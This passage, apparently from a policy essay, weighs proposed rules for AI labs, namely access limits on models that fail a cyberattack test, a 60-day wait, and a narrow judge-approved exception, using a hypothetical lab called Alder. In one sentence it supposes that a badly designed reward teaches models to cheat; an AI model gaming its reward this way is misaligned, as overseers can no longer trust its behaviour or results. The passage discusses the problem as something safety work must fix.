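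The rule on outside access would cause problems sooner. A model far better than its rivals at finding software flaws would fail the cyberattack test, so the lab could not share it with the people who maintain hospital systems or power grids. They would have to wait for another lab to release a similar model, and by then attackers could use it too.

The 60-day wait could also delay safety work. Suppose Alder finds that a badly designed reward is teaching its models to cheat, and only its newest model is good enough to help fix the next model's training. The fix would also make the next model more capable, so a judge who prefers false positives would count the work as research on stronger models and refuse it.

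An exception for uses that clearly reduce danger would help in all these cases, but whether a use qualifies is a matter of judgment, and Alder would claim the exception at every launch. A narrower exception could require the lab to name the users, the task and an end date, and require the judge to publish each approval once it was safe to do so. Hospital engineers could then use the model for a month to patch their systems while Alder's general release stayed on hold.
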